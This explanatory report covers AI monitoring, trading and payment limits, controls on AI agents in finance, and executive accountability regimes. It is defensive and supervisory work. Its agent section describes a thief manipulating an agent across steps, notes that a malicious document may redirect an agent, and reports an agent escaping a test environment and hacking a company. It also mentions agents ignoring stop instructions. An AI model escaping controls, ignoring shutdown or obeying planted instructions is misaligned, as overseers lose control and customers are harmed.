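Agents make the shortage of auditors worse. One agent may take hundreds of steps towards a goal and can go wrong at any of them, so the Financial Stability Board suggests in a draft that other AI may have to help with the monitoring, according to The Asian Banker. Broadly, a second program reads the first one's documents, decisions and activity logs, compares them with a set of rules or with its own answer, and alerts a person when something looks wrong. The person then reviews a few hundred alerts instead of millions of log entries.

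A good monitor could make it worthwhile to review some small loans. If it flagged 90% of the example lender's wrong decisions and 1% of the right ones, it would flag 342 errors and 186 correct decisions a day. About 65% of the flagged decisions would be wrong, and a review of a small loan pays for itself when the chance of error is above about 5.7%. The lender could hold those 528 applications before sending an answer and give them to 14 reviewers. System-wide monitoring would then select the cases for real-time review.

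The monitor can fail on the same cases as the lending software. If half of the 380 errors come from a faulty data feed and the monitor reads the same feed, it will probably miss all of those errors. In that case, it flags only 171 errors and misses 209, instead of the 38 the lender expected. The lender also gets fewer alerts than before, which looks like an improvement.

An institution can lower this risk by giving the monitor different data or a different method. For example, a monitor that reads the original payslip is more useful than one that rereads the extracted figure. The Financial Stability Board makes the same point about benchmarking, which compares one model's answers with another's. But the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record a warning from members that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies can cause correlated failures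 even where the underlying models differ.

So people need to audit some of the cases that the monitor passes. In 1,000 such cases, the example lender should find about two errors if the monitor works as promised, and about 11 if it shares the fault. At 200 audits a day, the lender can tell the difference in five days. In the Board's view, people remain just as accountable even where machines do most of the active monitoring.

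### How regulators and firms have shifted

Regulators and firms have been moving towards system-wide supervision during 2026, but the move is less uniform than some headlines suggest.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April and known as SR 26-2, replaced the earlier US guidance on model risk, SR 11-7. The OCC (2026) also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models. The new guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers conventional statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so it would apply to a scoring model like the example lender's. It excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving", although these are the systems whose individual steps people find hardest to review. The three agencies said they planned to ask for public comment on banks'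 use of these systems.

A bank is still responsible for the systems that the guidance leaves out. The Federal Reserve expects banks to choose suitable controls for them, and regulators can act if poor model risk management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, approves of removing a framework that did not fit language models but objects that nothing replaced it. It predicts that examiners will still ask how banks test and monitor agents. The OCC's November framework covers agents, which suggests that the prediction was right. The article also points out that one agent's output can become the next one's input, so a validator who tests each agent separately may miss an error that grows as it passes between them.

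In Britain, some of the pressure for system-wide supervision comes from firms. The Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025 and published a summary in February 2026. Several participants said that traditional validation could not continue in its current form as generative and agentic systems multiplied, because it relies on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs. They also thought that agents called the idea of a human in the loop into question, though their firms would be the ones paying for reviewers. Some wanted more effort on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system does. *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) states the doubts about human review more strongly than the Bank's summary does.

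*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board suggested that overall accountability matters more than putting a person in the loop. They considered human checks of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, and wanted firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process. Their argument is persuasive for a tool that writes thousands of summaries a day, but it was about generative AI, so it doesn't follow that a lender should stop reviewing doubtful large loans.

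The securities regulators' international body, IOSCO, published a toolkit in the same month. It is non-binding, is meant for regulators rather than firms, and covers the whole life of an AI system, including AI agents, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026). Investment Executive's *IOSCO takes on growing AI risk* reports that it contains metrics for tracking how firms use AI, as well as approaches to governance, disclosure and record-keeping. Some IOSCO members are experimenting with AI that assesses other AI, which the toolkit calls "AI as a judge". Firms' actual practices are less clear, and IOSCO opened a survey of them alongside the toolkit, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026).

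Unlike SR 26-2, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), addresses agents directly. It sets out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer agentic products in finance. A month earlier, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gave examples of good and poor practice to help firms apply existing rules to AI, as LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) explains.

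None of these texts removes human review. According to Turner, the Financial Stability Board's final report still includes human oversight, in proportion to the risks of each use, among its 12 voluntary practices. System-wide supervision also depends on institutions carrying it out, and only about half of the British firms surveyed in 2026 did ongoing monitoring. A bank that dismissed its reviewers before it had a working audit would have neither human review nor system-wide supervision.

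### Can statistics replace judgement of a person's case?

Defenders of real-time review can accept the arithmetic above and still object that an error rate describes a system, while an applicant is owed a decision about their own circumstances. When the example lender's auditors find 2% errors and no drift, they report that the system is working well, even though it has wronged 380 people that day and nobody is looking for them. IFoA's *It's Still Not Magic* (2026), a report by British actuaries, observes that "mostly right" may be good enough for some tasks in finance and dangerous for others.

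The lender chose to accept the 2%, and the applicants had no say. A better monitoring chart would not make that choice fair. Some facts are also missing from the data. The Chinese loan officers learned such facts by talking to applicants, and a sample audit after the decision would have come too late to use them.

However, a reviewer's judgement of a single case is often a statistical guess too, based on the applicants the reviewer happens to remember. A reviewer with 12 minutes and the same data as the software will probably guess less accurately. Statistics can also reveal patterns that case-by-case judgement misses. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the biased program's influence became visible only across thousands of choices.

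The objection is therefore strongest for applicants who know something important that is missing from the software's data. A lender could let applicants say on the form that their record leaves out something that matters, such as parental leave or a bureau's mistake, and hold those applications for a person to decide. With 190 such small-loan applications a day, the example lender would need five reviewers, and their work would pay for itself if the software would otherwise have got more than about 11 of the 190 wrong.

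## Limits and stop controls for trading, payments and AI agents

The example lender's audit can take 15 days to detect a fault that costs €57,000 a day. A trading firm can lose hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour, so it relies instead on kill switches and on hard limits that block bad orders automatically. Banks use related controls for payments, and regulators now want them for AI agents.

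A person sets a hard limit in advance, such as a maximum of $10 million for any single order, and software applies it to every order. This lets the firm trade at full speed, but the limit does not protect against risks that nobody anticipated when it was set.

### Limits on trading orders

The main American rule is the market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. It covers brokers that send orders to an exchange for themselves or for customers, and it stopped brokers from letting some customers trade through their connections without any checks. The broker's software must reject orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital threshold, orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker sets these limits, which must be reasonable, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls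 comply with the rule.

The EU's technical standard for algorithmic trading, RTS 6, is more detailed. The table shows common controls from the two sets of rules and what each control can miss.

| Control | What the software does | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum order size | Rejects an order above a set value or number of shares | A huge trade split into small orders |
| Price collar | Rejects an order priced too far from the market | Far too many orders at a normal price |
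| Capital threshold | Rejects orders that would take total exposure past a limit | Bad trades that stay below the limit |
| Message limit | Caps the number of orders sent in a given period | A few very large orders |
| Execution throttle | Switches a strategy off after a set number of repeated trades | Bad trades before the count runs out |

Under RTS 6, a strategy that has hit the execution throttle stays off until a designated employee turns it back on. A firm may send an order that a limit has blocked only in exceptional circumstances, and only after its risk staff have checked the order and a designated person has authorised it. This procedure is a form of real-time review that applies to individual orders blocked by a limit.

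RTS 6 also requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk team to monitor it in real time. Alerts must reach them within five seconds of the event. The firm must have a kill switch that can cancel all its unexecuted orders on every exchange at once.

Exchanges add price bands that apply to everyone. For most large American shares, trades normally have to stay within 5% of the average price over the past five minutes, so a share that has averaged $100 can trade between $95 and $105. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Price bands limit extreme price moves, but a firm can still ruin itself by trading very large quantities within them.

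### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, nearly collapsed on 1 August 2012. The SEC's order of October 2013 traces the failure to a routine software update. Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began that morning. When copying the code to the eight servers that sent out orders, a technician missed one, and nobody checked the work.

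The eighth server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched this function on, so orders meant for the new programme switched it on again. The old function should have stopped trading once it had filled a customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades without retesting the function, so it kept sending orders.

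The system made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight was left owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. By comparison, a fault that made every small-loan decision at the example lender wrong would cause about €4,000 of harm a minute.

Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent a group of employees 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and people generally didn't read them. When trading went wrong, the staff had no written procedure to follow. They tried to diagnose the fault while the system was still trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too.

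Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades collected. That limit could have saved the firm, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The firm's main risk screen depended on a person watching it and raised no automatic alerts about its exposure. At that morning's average pace, Knight's positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Even a five-second alert of the kind RTS 6 requires would have arrived after Knight had built up about $12 million in positions.

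Firms need kill switches, which is the usual lesson drawn from Knight, but a kill switch helps only if someone is willing to use it before understanding the problem. Knight's engineers spent the 45 minutes trying to understand it. An automatic limit can stop trading without anyone diagnosing the problem first. The SEC suggested an even simpler check, comparing the orders entering the system with those leaving it. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the market access rule.

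### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, software at Citigroup's London trading business stopped part of a trader's mistake, whereas people at Knight had failed to stop a software fault. The trader wanted to sell $58 million of shares but entered 58 million as the number of units instead of the dollar value, which created a basket worth $444 billion, according to the final notice the FCA published in May 2024.

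The software showed 711 warnings in a single pop-up window, with only the first 18 lines visible. The trader dismissed them all, which did not require scrolling down. Hard limits then blocked $255 billion of the basket. The remaining $189 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended sale, went to an algorithm due to sell it in portions over the rest of the day. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order, and some European share indices dropped sharply for a few minutes. Citigroup lost about $48 million on the trades, and two British regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

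The warnings were soft limits, which a person could click past. Traders who see many such warnings often learn that they rarely matter, much as reviewers stop reading an agent's approval requests. The number of warnings probably made things worse, and a single line showing the basket's value of $444 billion would have been much harder to ignore.

The hard limits worked on the orders they covered, but the FCA found that Citigroup lacked others that would have rejected the whole basket. Even a $1 billion cap on the basket's total value would have done so. The algorithm's slow pace contained the damage. It had sold less than 1% of what it received, which gave the trader time to notice. The firm's monitoring staff helped less, as the FCA found they were too slow to escalate internal alerts about the trades. A speed limit is therefore worth having even when a firm believes its other limits are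 sound, because it gives people a chance to intervene.

If a firm sets hard limits too low, they block genuine orders, and traders respond by splitting orders or asking for higher limits. A limit can also stay too high after someone raises it for one unusual client and forgets to lower it again. A firm can reduce both problems by making exceptions expire at the end of the day and regularly comparing each limit with the largest genuine orders of recent months.

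### What a kill switch leaves behind

A kill switch cancels orders that are still waiting, but it can't undo completed trades. If Knight had stopped its system after ten minutes, it would still have owned many unwanted shares that it had to sell at a loss. Stopping can also add risk by interrupting a hedge. If a firm buys one stock and the switch is triggered before it can sell another to offset it, the firm is left with an unhedged position.

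Many firms stopping at once can also hurt the market. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, many automated trading systems paused in response to sudden price moves, according to a joint report by the SEC and the US futures regulator. Pausing was sensible for each firm, but it removed buyers from the market while prices were falling. A five-second pause on the exchange that traded the main stock-index futures seems to have worked better, because it stopped buyers and sellers together. Prices there then steadied and recovered.

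For a lender, the cost of stopping is mostly delay. Suppose the example lender switches its small-loan software off for a day to repair the fault that costs €57,000 a day. It avoids that harm but makes 19,000 applicants wait. If the delay costs each of them more than €3 on average, the lender should leave the software running during the repair. If every decision is wrong, that threshold rises to €294 per applicant.

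It therefore helps to have an option between leaving a system running and shutting it down. The Financial Stability Board's draft describes a graduated kill switch, in which a system moves from autonomous to human operation. The example lender's 25 reviewers could take over up to 1,000 applications a day, so they could handle those affected by the fault while the software decides the rest. This is possible only if the lender already knows how to separate those applications and has practised doing it.

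### Holding a suspicious payment

A bank can hold a suspicious payment instead of refusing it. The bank then asks the customer about the payment, checks the receiving account, and releases or cancels the payment. This doesn't work for trading orders, because a delay defeats their purpose.

Instant payments leave almost no time for human review. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer instant euro transfers, which arrive within ten seconds at any hour. Software must decide whether to hold a payment, and a person can review only the payments it holds. The bank also checks whether the recipient's name matches the account number and warns the customer if it doesn't. But the warning is another soft limit, and a fraudster on the phone can tell the victim to expect it and ignore it.

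Holding a payment is worthwhile if the fraud it prevents outweighs the cost of the check and the harm to honest customers. Let *p* be the chance that the payment is fraudulent, *A* the amount lost if the bank releases it, and *q* the share of held frauds that the check exposes. The check costs *c*, and delaying an honest payment does harm *B*. The bank should hold the payment when

pqA > c + (1 − p)B

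which is the same as

p > (c + B) / (qA + B)

Suppose the example lender also runs current accounts. Each payment check costs €8 and detects half of the frauds, as its loan reviews do. Delaying an honest payment causes €40 of harm on average.

| Payment | Harm from delaying it if honest | Hold if the chance of fraud exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| €300 transfer | €40 | about 25% |
| €6,000 transfer | €40 | about 1.6% |
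| €6,000 deposit due today on a flat | €2,000 | about 40% |

The fraud software may be unable to distinguish the two €6,000 payments. They differ in the customer's circumstances, which the bank could learn about by asking what the payment is for. But fraudsters also invent deadlines, so the answer needs some checking.

Fraud is rare, so most flagged payments are legitimate even when the software is good. Suppose customers send 100,000 transfers a day, of which 100 are fraudulent. If the software flags 80% of the fraudulent transfers and 1% of the legitimate ones, it flags 80 fraudulent and 999 legitimate transfers. A flagged payment therefore has about a 7.4% chance of being fraudulent. That chance justifies holding a €6,000 transfer but not a €300 one, for which a text message asking the customer to confirm would be more sensible. Reviewing all 1,079 flagged payments each day would take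 27 employees.

The value of *q* depends on what happens during the hold. A victim who believes the fraudster on the phone is from the bank's security team may lie to the real bank, and will say yes if an employee just asks "Did you authorise this?" Delay can help because the victim may talk to a relative or the fraudster may give up. Since October 2024, British banks have been allowed to delay a payment by up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and need the time to contact the customer or someone else. They generally have to tell the customer about the delay and the reason for it, and they are liable for any resulting interest and charges.

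Who bears the loss also affects the bank's choice. If a customer who falls for a scam gets nothing back, a bank that counts only its own costs will set *A* close to zero and release nearly every payment. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most such victims up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, so both now bear part of *A*. They may also be tempted to hold too many payments, since they don't bear most of *B*. This would hurt customers whose honest payments look unusual, such as someone who suddenly sends a large sum abroad for a parent's operation.

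### How an agent's small steps add up

It can be hard to say which of an AI agent's steps is the decision. According to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026), financial firms already use agents for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work. In its draft, the Financial Stability Board found little evidence of fully autonomous use of generative AI in trading, but it says firms are exploring agents that scan news, generate trading signals and prepare orders in sequence.

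Suppose the example lender has an agent that answers customers' emails, updates their details and pays out approved loans. On Monday, a thief gets the agent to change a customer's phone number without the customer's knowledge. On Tuesday, the thief resets the customer's password with a code sent to the new phone. The agent records a new bank account for the customer on Wednesday and pays a €6,000 loan into it on Thursday. Each step looks routine, and a reviewer who saw only Thursday's payment would find an approved loan going to the account on file.

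Amounts can add up in the same way. An agent that can pay up to €1,000 without approval can send 30 payments of €900, totalling €27,000. A limit on single payments would also not have stopped the rule-following agent that paid out loans on 200 unfinished files, because each loan was of an ordinary size. Citigroup's limits had the same flaw, because nobody had capped the total. Limits should therefore cover the total per day and per recipient, and the number of payments per hour.

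Errors can also grow as they pass from one agent to the next, and a limit on each agent will not catch them. Ramasamy S, who responded to the draft as an individual, argues that the Board should say more about hand-offs between agents. If one agent reads a payslip and another prepares the payment, the lender could have the first agent report how uncertain the figure is, or could check the original payslip again before paying.

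### Permissions, second approvals and triggers

The safest way to prevent an agent from taking an action is to withhold the access it would need. The Financial Stability Board recommends "least privilege", giving an agent, and any agents it starts, only the access needed for the task. The example lender's email agent needs to read a customer's contact details, but it doesn't need the power both to change bank accounts and to pay out loans. If the lender gives those two powers to separate systems, an attacker has to fool both. The draft also describes permissions that change with the situation, so that an agent could open a customer's file while handling that customer's complaint and lose access when the case closes.

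The lender has to enforce these limits outside the agent, because an agent instructed never to pay more than €1,000 may misinterpret the instruction, or a malicious document may cause it to do something else. The payment system itself should reject any payment above that amount. For the same reason, the Board suggests restricting agents' direct access to payment systems and having a person carry out the payment.

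Dual authorisation, which the draft suggests for larger sums, is less effective if both people see the same misleading information. In August 2020, Citibank meant to pay about $8 million of interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon but also sent them almost $900 million of its own money. Three people had approved the payment. A federal judge found in 2021 that all three had misunderstood the same screen and believed that ticking one box would keep the rest of the money inside the bank. In 2022, an appeals court ruled that the bank could recover the roughly $500 million that some lenders had refused to return.

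The example lender can estimate the value of a second reviewer on large loans. If the two reviewers decide separately and the lender accepts a correction from either, they catch 75% of the machine's errors instead of 50%, but they also overturn about twice as many correct decisions. The gain per loan rises from about €40 to €50. If the second reviewer misses the same errors as the first, the lender pays another €8 without catching any more errors. Giving the second reviewer different evidence, such as a call to the employer, would be better than showing both reviewers the same page.

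An approval trigger is a condition under which the agent must stop and wait for a person. Too many triggers cause approval fatigue, so the lender has to choose them carefully. A trigger based only on the amount would have missed the thief. Better triggers for that case would be a change of bank account within a week of a payment, or a payment to an account that already receives another customer's loan. The reviewer should then see the week's changes together, since the payment looks harmless without them.

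Action logs make this possible. The draft asks institutions to record an agent's reasoning at each decision point, the data and tools it used, and the outcome, including the agent's own interpretation of success. That interpretation can help show whether the agent was pursuing the wrong goal. The lender should also keep records from the systems the agent accessed, which don't depend on the agent's honesty or accuracy. It should connect the log to the triggers, because a log that staff read only after a loss can't prevent that loss. If a task requires one customer's file and the agent opens 500, the software can then suspend its access within seconds.

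JPMorgan Chase, in its response to the consultation, wants each agent to have its own identifier where this helps with monitoring. Depending on the use, the records might also show which person, program or other agent started, configured, approved or supervised the agent. If a bank runs 50 agents under one login and one of them makes a wrong payment, the bank may have to stop all 50 because it can't tell which one made it.

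Agents also need a kill switch that works even if they ignore an instruction to stop. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, which OpenAI published in 2023, treated a person's ability to interrupt an agent as a basic safeguard. The Express Tribune reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The bank should therefore be able to withdraw the agent's passwords and access rights, cancel its queued payments and stop any other agents it has started. Someone then has to finish or reverse any incomplete work, such as a loan that the customer has been sent a contract for but hasn't received.

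### What the final guidance changed

The Financial Stability Board published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. According to The Express Tribune, the Board strengthened the advice on agents because of feedback on the June draft, institutions' growing interest in the technology, and the distinct risks and controls involved. Turner adds that the revisions cover documentation, transparency and outside suppliers.

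| | June draft | October final guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of an agent's actions | People approve at "appropriate checkpoints", for example before high-risk actions | Firms set clear, risk-based triggers for human approval |
| Intensity of oversight | Suited to each use | More intensive for higher-risk uses |
| Agents and employees | Treat agents as "synthetic employees" | The advice is gone, and firms should recognise that agents don't reason as people do |

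The draft already called for people to approve high-risk actions, so the change to triggers is smaller than it may look. Its main value is that an institution can write down and test a clear trigger. The rule "Staff approve important payments" leaves the agent or its developers to decide what is important. An examiner can check a rule such as "Staff approve any payment above €5,000, and any payment within seven days of a change of account" by sending a test payment through the system.

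The Board's draft suggested extending personnel controls to agents as their use grows. The comparison has some merit, since employees have identities, restricted access and managers, and a bank takes away their passwords when they leave. JPMorgan Chase accepted that some controls on agents may resemble controls on employees but objected to the draft's wording, preferring to focus on the capabilities that make an agent's actions traceable. The final text gives a different reason for caution: agents may interpret the goals people set for them in unexpected ways.

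Comparing an AI agent to a new employee is most misleading when a bank decides how much authority to delegate. A new employee who may approve payments of up to €10,000 works slowly, worries about losing the job, and will probably ask a colleague about a file that looks strange. At 40 files a day, a misunderstanding could lead to at most €400,000 in mistaken payments by evening. An agent with the same authority could repeat the mistake across 1,000 files and pay out €10 million without flagging any of them.

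## Who is responsible for human control inside the institution

If an AI agent paid out €10 million by mistake, regulators would look for a person who should have prevented it, because no penalty would make the agent more careful. In several countries, institutions have to name that person in advance. This person, called an accountable executive, is a senior person who answers to the regulator for an area of the business, including its automated decisions.

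### The argument for personal responsibility

The legal scholars Ross Buckley, Dirk Zetzsche, Douglas Arner and Brian Tang argue that this is the best way to govern AI systems that regulators can't see into. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Zetzsche, Arner and colleagues, 2020) gives three reasons why regulators struggle to control such systems from outside. A bank knows more about its software than the regulator does, and the supplier may know more than the bank. The software's behaviour also depends on its data, so a model that passed an inspection may act differently later. And AI systems affect one another in ways that an inspection of any single system would miss.

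Buckley, Zetzsche and colleagues (2021), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, conclude that regulators should work through the institution's own managers. If the law makes a senior manager responsible for an AI system, that manager will demand the tests and records that a regulator can't easily obtain, because their career is at stake. The bank also can no longer use the excuse that nobody understood the software. Zetzsche, Arner and colleagues, in *Regulating AI in Finance*, state that managers are responsible for themselves, their staff, their outside contractors and their IT, including AI, even when it doesn't perform as they intended.

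The argument shows that regulators can't see inside these systems, but it doesn't follow that executives can. Executives do have better access, because they can order a test, delay a launch or refuse to pay a supplier. The argument is therefore strong for anything the bank could find out if it tried, but weaker for what nobody knows.

Buckley and colleagues propose three tools to support the responsible manager. One is due diligence, in which the manager records the system's characteristics and checks its data for bias, gaps and poor quality before the institution buys or launches it. At the example lender, this would have revealed that the "document handling" program supplies the income figure for the credit model. Buckley and colleagues want every characteristic recorded, which is feasible for a credit score but hardly for a large language model, whose own developers keep discovering new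 behaviour.

For as long as the institution uses an AI system, someone has to be able to explain what the system does, what its limits are and what could go wrong, in as much detail as the risk and the audience require.

Review committees add independent advice from several disciplines, but managers and the board of directors remain responsible. The paper's example is Axon, a maker of police body cameras, which followed its ethics board's advice not to put facial recognition in its cameras. But the ethics board could only advise, and in 2022 Axon announced a drone armed with a Taser against the ethics board's recommendation. Nine of the ethics board's members resigned.

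None of these tools requires a person to approve individual decisions, even though the paper's subtitle is "Putting the Human in the Loop". The human is a manager who tests the system before launch, knows its limits and can switch it off, which is system-wide supervision. Buckley and colleagues come closest to real-time review when they discuss AI systems that learn to collude. They welcome a World Economic Forum suggestion that people oversee such systems' decisions, but doubt that it would always be enough when collusion is very profitable. Under the proposal, a manager responsible for a lending system could still decide that some loans need a reviewer.

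### Dividing the work at the example lender

The executive can't personally test every model or read every file, so banks usually divide the work into three "lines of defence". The people who run a system control it from day to day, an independent risk function challenges them, and internal audit checks whether both groups did their jobs.

In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 84% of firms had an accountable person for their AI framework, but most split accountability for individual uses among three or more people or bodies. Some sharing is unavoidable, but it becomes dangerous when each party assumes that another is watching for a particular error.

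The table shows one workable way to divide responsibility at the example lender. The accountable executive is the head of lending, and the owner of the use case is the manager who runs the loan software every day.

| Role | Materiality threshold | Stopping the software | When an error gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Approves the total harm the lender will tolerate | Can order a stop | Answers for that tolerance and for the budget |
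| Accountable executive | Sets the threshold | Can stop it, and alone can restart it | Answers to the regulator for the whole arrangement |
| Owner of the use case | Proposes a figure, with evidence | Must stop it when an agreed alarm sounds | Answers for known faults that remain |
| Reviewer | Reports harmful cases below the threshold | Can hold any case and call for a stop | Answers for skipping a required check |
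| Independent risk function | Can veto the figure | Can stop it without the owner's consent | Answers for tests it should have run |
| Internal audit | Checks the reasoning behind the figure | Tells the board if nobody acts | Answers for missing a control that didn't work |
| Outside supplier | Provides error data | Must warn the lender of faults | Answers to the lender under the contract |

The executive sets the threshold because the executive answers for its consequences. The lender's break-even figure of €995 depends on estimates of harm and error rates. A lending team under pressure to save money may skew those estimates in its own favour, so the risk function needs a veto.

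Several people can stop the software, but only one can restart it. Stopping it unnecessarily for an hour delays about 800 small-loan applicants, while a fault that made every small-loan decision wrong for an hour would do about €237,500 of harm. The lender should therefore make stopping easy and forgive false alarms. It should be much stricter about restarting, because the person who most wants the system back is often the one whose targets depend on it.

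Suppose the software misreads a salary and refuses a €20,000 loan, and a reviewer confirms the refusal. If the payslip was in the file and the reviewer skipped a required look at it, the reviewer answers to the lender. If the file contained no payslip, the owner who designed the file and the executive who accepted the design are at fault. If a smaller loan was refused without review because it fell below the review threshold, the executive and the board answer for that threshold. In each case the executive still answers to the regulator, and the customer can seek a remedy from the lender without first finding out which employee was at fault.

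### The UK regime and "reasonable steps"

Britain introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators found it hard to hold individual bankers responsible for failures. It has covered banks since 2016, insurers since 2018 and most other financial firms since December 2019. Regulators approve the people in the most senior roles, each of whom has a written statement of responsibilities. Firms certify other staff who could do significant harm, and basic conduct rules apply to most employees.

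Under the regime's duty of responsibility, the regulator has to prove three things before it can penalise a senior manager:

- the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
- the manager was responsible for that part of the business at the time;
- the manager did not take the steps that one could reasonably expect of someone in that position to prevent the breach or stop it.

A 2013 law would have made managers prove they had taken reasonable steps, but Parliament removed that requirement in May 2016, two months after the regime began. The FCA says it will judge managers by what a competent person would have done in their position at the time.

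A bad result alone therefore does not make an executive liable. Suppose the fault that costs the example lender's customers €57,000 a day, and that a small audit detects after 15 days, also puts the lender in breach of its duties to them. An executive who had approved the audit on sensible grounds and restricted the software the day after the alarm would have a good defence, despite €855,000 of harm. An executive who left the alarm unanswered for another 30 days, while the harm grew by €1.7 million, would not have a good defence.

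A case at TSB, a British bank, shows how a regulator applies the standard to technology, although it did not involve AI. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers' records from a system belonging to Lloyds, its former owner, to a new platform. Sabis, an IT subsidiary of TSB's Spanish owner, Sabadell, had built the platform and was to run it. The data arrived intact, but the platform failed at once. Customers had trouble using branches, online banking and the mobile app, and TSB did not return to normal until December. It paid £32.7 million in redress and, in 2022, £48.65 million in fines.

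In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that regulates banks' soundness, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. As a senior manager, Abarca was responsible for TSB's arrangement with its supplier Sabis, which itself relied on 85 other suppliers. Sabis had confirmed in writing that it was ready, but the PRA found that Abarca had not ensured that TSB obtained enough assurance of Sabis's readiness or formally reassessed its ability to do the job as the project went on. The PRA applied a conduct rule that requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulations.

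Abarca's failure was to accept too little evidence from the people who wrote the code and ran the tests, work he was not expected to do himself. An executive who buys a credit model relying on the supplier's letter about its accuracy is in much the same position, and most of the British firms surveyed in 2026 rely mainly on such assurances. Abarca's fine was modest, at less than 0.2% of the bank's after a 30% discount for settling. For an executive, the damage to reputation from such a public finding is probably worse than the fine.

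### Australia, Hong Kong, Singapore and the United States

Other regimes differ mainly in how they identify the responsible person and what can happen to that person.

| | Who answers | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Senior managers whom the regulators approve | Fine or ban |
| Australia | Accountable persons on a public register | Loss of bonus or disqualification |
| Hong Kong (securities firms) | A manager in charge of each core function | Discipline under existing law |
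| Singapore | Whoever actually runs a core function | A worse regulatory assessment of the firm |
| United States | No general requirement to name anyone | Fine or ban for the person's own misconduct |

Australia introduced accountability rules for executives at large banks in 2018. A broader law, the Financial Accountability Regime, replaced those rules in March 2024 and was extended to insurers and pension funds a year later. It requires accountable persons to take reasonable steps to prevent serious damage to the institution's financial standing and material breaches of certain laws. A 2020 proposal, described by Buckley and colleagues, would have let regulators seek fines from executives who failed in these duties. Parliament left that out of the final law, but executives involved in the institution's own breach can still be fined.

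Hong Kong's securities regulator lists eight core functions, including IT, and a firm must put at least one manager in charge of each. In a small firm, one person may manage several. A named manager is therefore always responsible for technology, but responsibility for a faulty trading model could fall to the manager for IT, for risk or for the business line. In 2024 the same regulator added a form of real-time review. When a firm uses a language model to give investment advice, a person must check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the client.

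Singapore's guidelines, in effect since September 2021, apply to managers based on their actual duties, regardless of job title and even if they work abroad. This is useful for AI because a bank's local branch often runs models built by a team at its head office. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but a firm that ignores them can expect a less favorable assessment from its regulator.

The United States has no comparable regime. The Federal Reserve proposed guidance on senior managers' responsibilities at the largest institutions in 2018, but had not adopted it when Buckley and colleagues wrote in 2021. American regulators can fine and ban individual bankers, but they need to show that the person broke the law, acted unsafely or breached a duty, which can take years. Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 employees, mostly junior, between 2011 and 2016 for opening accounts that customers hadn't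 asked for. The OCC did not penalise the former chief executive, John Stumpf, until January 2020, when he agreed to pay $17.5 million and accept a lifetime ban from banking.

An American bank can still draw up a responsibility table like the example lender's, but before something goes wrong, no regulator holds a copy naming the person responsible for each task.

### The Treasury Committee's request for guidance

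Britain has no regulations specific to AI, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, so executives have to work out what "reasonable steps" means for AI from rules that mostly don't mention it. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised regulators for a "wait and see" approach in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026). According to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026), the committee wanted the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year. The guidance would explain what consumer protection rules require of firms that use AI, and how well a senior manager has to understand an AI system to answer for it. It also called for stress tests of AI-driven market shocks.

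The committee published the replies on 16 April (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The Bank of England rejected the charge that it was waiting to act. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), Deputy Governor Breeden pointed to the Bank's survey, roundtables and 2023 principles on model risk, and said that AI would be a key topic in the PRA's dealings with firms in 2026. Under those principles, the PRA already expects the banks they cover to name a senior manager responsible for managing model risk overall. Breeden agreed that stress tests were valuable and described work on scenarios, including simulations of whether AI trading agents would herd.

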